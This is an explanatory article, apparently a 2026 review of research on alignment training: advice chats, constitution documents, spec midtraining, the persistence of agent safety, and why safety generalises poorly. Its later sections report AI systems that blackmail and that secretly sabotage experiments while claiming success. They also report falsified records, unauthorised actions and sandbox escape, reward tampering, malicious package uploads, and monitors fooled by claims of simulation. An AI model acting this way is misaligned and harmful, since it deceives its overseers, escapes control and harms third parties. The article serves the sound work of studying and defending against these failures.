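| Near-copies with ethical reasons (85 million tokens) | about 1% |
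| Advice chats (3 million tokens) | about 1% |
| Advice chats without the final rewrite | 19% |

Training on the advice chats thus worked as well as training on about 28 times as much data of the other kind. It also gave the best overall result on a wider automated audit of misconduct, where training on near-copies had brought no improvement. Anthropic's released models followed the same pattern. Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on near-copies, almost never resorted to blackmail but misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 in situations unlike those it had trained on.

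After training on the advice chats, a model in the blackmail test listed five options, including blackmail and spreading the gossip about Kyle. It chose to comply with the shutdown because the company's leaders had legitimately approved it.

### Format and content

Good reasons in the answers mattered more than the chat format. If the format had been the main obstacle, training on near-copies should have worked well and training on advice chats badly. Advice chats without the final rewrite barely helped, so their topic and format can't explain the result.

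But format still has some effect. In a separate experiment, Kutasov and colleagues took reinforcement learning tasks in which a user made a harmful request in an ordinary chat. They kept the requests but added definitions of tools that were never needed and longer, more varied system prompts. Mixing these tasks into the training made the model improve faster on the misconduct tests, though the effect was small but significant. Because the researchers changed the tools and the system prompts together, the experiment doesn't show how much the tools contributed.

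A likely reason is that a model trained only on bare chats partly associates good behaviour with bare chats, much as the models Dubiński and colleagues tested associated misconduct with coding cues. Varying the surroundings makes this kind of association harder to learn.

### Stories and documents

Kutasov and colleagues also trained base models on text that included invented blog posts, papers and podcast transcripts about Claude's constitution, and stories about AIs that behave well. The text contained no agent tasks and none of the model's own replies. Many of the stories were about difficult but ordinary conversations and described how the AI reasoned and stayed calm. Training on a large mixture of documents and stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories targeted blackmail.

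Models learned the constitution's contents better from documents than from the same information rewritten as chats. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, while a chat full of unfamiliar claims may partly teach them that the Assistant makes things up. But the models had not fully taken on the character, since they gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think.

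These gains lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, and models that started out better aligned than others remained so. Kutasov and colleagues did not test whether the gains would last through training that rewards cheating, and they don't claim that their methods would prevent a model from learning to cheat.

Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score on the blackmail test, according to Anthropic. This is weak evidence of good behaviour in general, because Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were trained on near-copies of the test, and later models' pretraining data could have included descriptions of it. To avoid the pretraining problem, the researchers ran their experiments on models pretrained before Anthropic published the test.

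### Explaining the rules before training on examples

*Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar idea on open models. Between pretraining and instruction tuning, the researchers trained a model on documents that discuss its specification, the developer's description of how it should behave.

What a model learns from chats can depend on the explanation it already has for the behavior in them. In a simple demonstration, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were trained on the same chats about cheese, which expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. One copy had first been trained on documents that explained these preferences as a liking for affordable things, and it later preferred cheaper art and transport. The other had first been trained on documents that explained them as pro-American values, and it later took more pro-American political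 positions.

The researchers then used a specification that discussed self-preservation and why good ends don't justify harmful means, and tuned the models on single-turn chats afterward. On agentic misalignment tests, the misconduct rate fell from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B and from 54% to 7% for Qwen3-32B. Tuning on chats with written reasoning, but without the documents, gave rates of 48% and 14%. With many more of those chats, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents, so the documents may mainly reduce the number of examples a model needs.

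Li and colleagues (not the group that edited finished conversations) also compared specifications. Models given bare rules sometimes reinterpreted a safety rule to justify a harmful act. Qwen2.5 did this in 20% of cases, compared with 12% when the rules were more detailed and 2% when the specification explained the values behind the rules.

### Safe behaviour on everyday tasks

An agent can also cause harm without a goal of its own, by acting too soon. Plaut studied this with ToolEmu, a set of 144 tasks. One language model simulates the agent's tools, and another gives the agent's actions separate scores from 0 to 3 for safety and helpfulness. In one task, a user says that a patient needs a larger dose of metformin, a diabetes drug, but doesn't give the dose. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 guessed 1,500 mg twice a day and entered it in the patient's records. Its actions scored 3 for helpfulness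 and 1 for safety.

All 19 open models that Plaut tested tended to act at the first opportunity instead of finding out more. Their developers' safety training had evidently not prepared them for such tasks. The weakness isn't universal, since one judge gave GPT-5 an average of 2.62 for safety, while no open model scored above 1.80.

Plaut then used DPO to train four open models on pairs of better and worse runs from half the tasks, and tested them on the other half. After safety training, Qwen asked the user for the dose. To see whether such gains would last, Plaut next trained the models for helpfulness alone and calculated

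persistence = (S_both − S_help) / (S_safe − S_help)

where S_both is the safety score after both kinds of training, S_help the score after helpfulness training only, and S_safe the score after safety training only. If these were 2.34, 1.5 and 2.5, persistence would be 0.84, which is the average Plaut found. In other words, 84% of the safety gain remained. In the reverse order, only about 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived.

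This result is more encouraging than those from chat models, where even harmless further training can weaken refusals. It may not hold for agents in general. Plaut used one benchmark and fairly small models, and could not rule out that the helpfulness training was ineffective. The test tasks also came from the same collection as the training tasks, so the study measures how well safety lasts through later training but does not test whether it carries over to other kinds of tasks.

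Across all the training arrangements, gains in safety also closely tracked losses in helpfulness, and vice versa, even when Plaut trained the models for both at once. An agent can get full marks for both by looking up the missing information before acting, so the tasks themselves don't force this trade-off. The training data included runs that did this, but the models didn't learn to imitate them.

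### Why safety may be harder to transfer

Slutzky, Slor and colleagues argue that safe behaviour is harder to generalise because the relationship between a task and the safe way to do it is more complicated. In their paper, *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026), a simulated drone has to reach a target. If safety doesn't matter, a small change in the target's position changes the best route only slightly. If the drone has to avoid a forbidden area on the way, the same change might switch the best route from one side of the area to the other.

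The Lipschitz constant measures this sensitivity. For a rule f that assigns a way of acting to each task t, it is

Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(t₁) − f(t₂)‖ / ‖t₁ − t₂‖ over all pairs of different tasks

A high value means a small change in the task can require a large change in behaviour, so experience with one task is a poorer guide to the next.

The researchers analysed a simple control problem in which the system's state x changes according to

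xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + D wₜ

where u is the agent's action, w is a disturbance, and A, B and D are fixed matrices. An unsafe controller ignores the worst case, while a safe one prepares for the most damaging disturbances allowed. Under certain conditions, they proved that

Lip(safe) ≥ c × Lip(unsafe), with c = α³ / ( ‖A‖ × (2 + 4 ‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖) )

Here R sets the penalty for acting, and α, which is at most 1, depends on the relationship between A, B and R. The number c can be arbitrarily large, but it can also be below 1, in which case the theorem doesn't show that safety is harder. In the researchers' simulations, however, the safe rule was consistently more sensitive.

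They also trained agents to imitate teachers that either followed or ignored safety requirements. The language model agent was a one-billion-parameter Llama model that handled customer records in a simulated web browser, with GPT-5.2 as its teacher. The table shows how far each agent's behaviour was from its teacher's, using different scales for the two settings.

| Agent | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
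|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Drone | Avoids forbidden areas | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| Drone | Prepares for disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| Language model | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |
| Language model | Follows safety requirements | 16.48 | 25.94 |

The gap is much smaller for the language model than for the drone, but it is in the same direction. Part of the gap may exist because the teacher had the safety requirements in its context, while the Llama model received only the task, the web pages and its earlier commands, so it had to infer the requirements from examples. Slutzky and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only imitation. Training that explains the reasons for a rule might simplify what the model has to learn, which would fit the results with Claude and Qwen.

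Good results with explanations have not settled the question. Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026) wrote for another Anthropic team, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

### Failures outside the old tests

Serious incidents in 2026 involved agents. In one, about 700 OpenAI agents joined a July break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the independent evaluator METR reported in August. Redwood Research, another outside group that examined the case, described the agents' motive as seeking a high score rather than pursuing a longer-term scheme, according to Fortune (2026).

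Anthropic found four incidents of its own, all during cybersecurity exercises that a partner had built. The Claude models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the main public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used login details from one of them to enter a real security company's database.

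Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation. At first, Anthropic largely accepted this as the explanation for the model's actions. For a later assessment, Anthropic reran the model from points in the transcript, changing the evidence it received. Stronger signs that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to mention possible harm but hardly changed its actions. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing and that it pursued the task recklessly.

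In the exercises, the models were told to attack a target, and the usual safeguards against hacking were off. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. This was partly because no test had combined conflicting evidence about whether the setting was simulated with a task that had no permitted solution.

Newer simulations also revealed failures that the blackmail test would miss. One scenario in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) involved a fictional experiment that would remove a model's ability to report on itself. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had objected to the experiment, secretly sabotaged it in 11 of 20 runs. In one of those runs, it replaced a key file with zeros and reported that the job had succeeded. Ten of the other 11 models never interfered secretly, but several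 often interfered openly without permission. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 13 of 20 runs.

In another scenario, GPT-5.5 rewrote a financial record to help a company founder hide a payment to himself, then refused to falsify the board's minutes. In other runs, it recognised the fraud and disobeyed the user by warning investors. Lynch and colleagues deliberately searched for failures and tailored the scenarios to some of the models, so these figures don't show how often such failures happen in practice or which developer's models are safest.

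### Changes in training and testing

Anthropic now trains Claude on documents about its constitution, chats with carefully reasoned answers, and more varied tasks. It has also changed how it checks reinforcement learning tasks. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that tasks a model can solve by cheating, or only by cheating, contribute disproportionately to misconduct.

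In February, the company discarded three days of training for Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" in its code, even when nobody had mentioned one. In April, it stopped all changes to its training tasks for about a month and rebuilt the system that runs them. It flagged more than 10% of the tasks for problems such as rewarding cheating, and reinstated them only after fixing the problems.

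To see the effects of such flaws, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real task environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model broke out of its restricted computing environment, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy a grader, it also gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the same model before this training nor several released Claude models misbehaved to that degree. This is good evidence that training for results can damage a model's existing alignment, and improving how the model behaves in advice chats doesn't remove that risk.

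After the July incidents, Anthropic paused some cybersecurity tests and its riskier training tasks. OpenAI had also paused some work on its models over safety concerns, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Fortune reported that both companies have named their reinforcement learning tasks as one source of the problem. Anthropic's cybersecurity tests now run with a classifier that can block an attempted escape before the tool call takes effect. The company has also asked outside testers to state the permitted targets in the prompt and to check that each task has a solution.

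Anthropic's new pre-release tests include a faulty exercise that can be solved only by going outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Before doing so, the newer models always stated, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so Anthropic is cautious about what the lower rate implies for real systems. Adding more alignment tasks to reinforcement learning also reduced biased reasoning on a separate test, which may explain part of the improvement.

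Anthropic also tested a monitor that reads an agent's written reasoning after a run, but it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Written reasoning may also become less informative in future. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning than earlier Claude models could, so Anthropic's interpretability team is working on monitors that read a model's activations directly.
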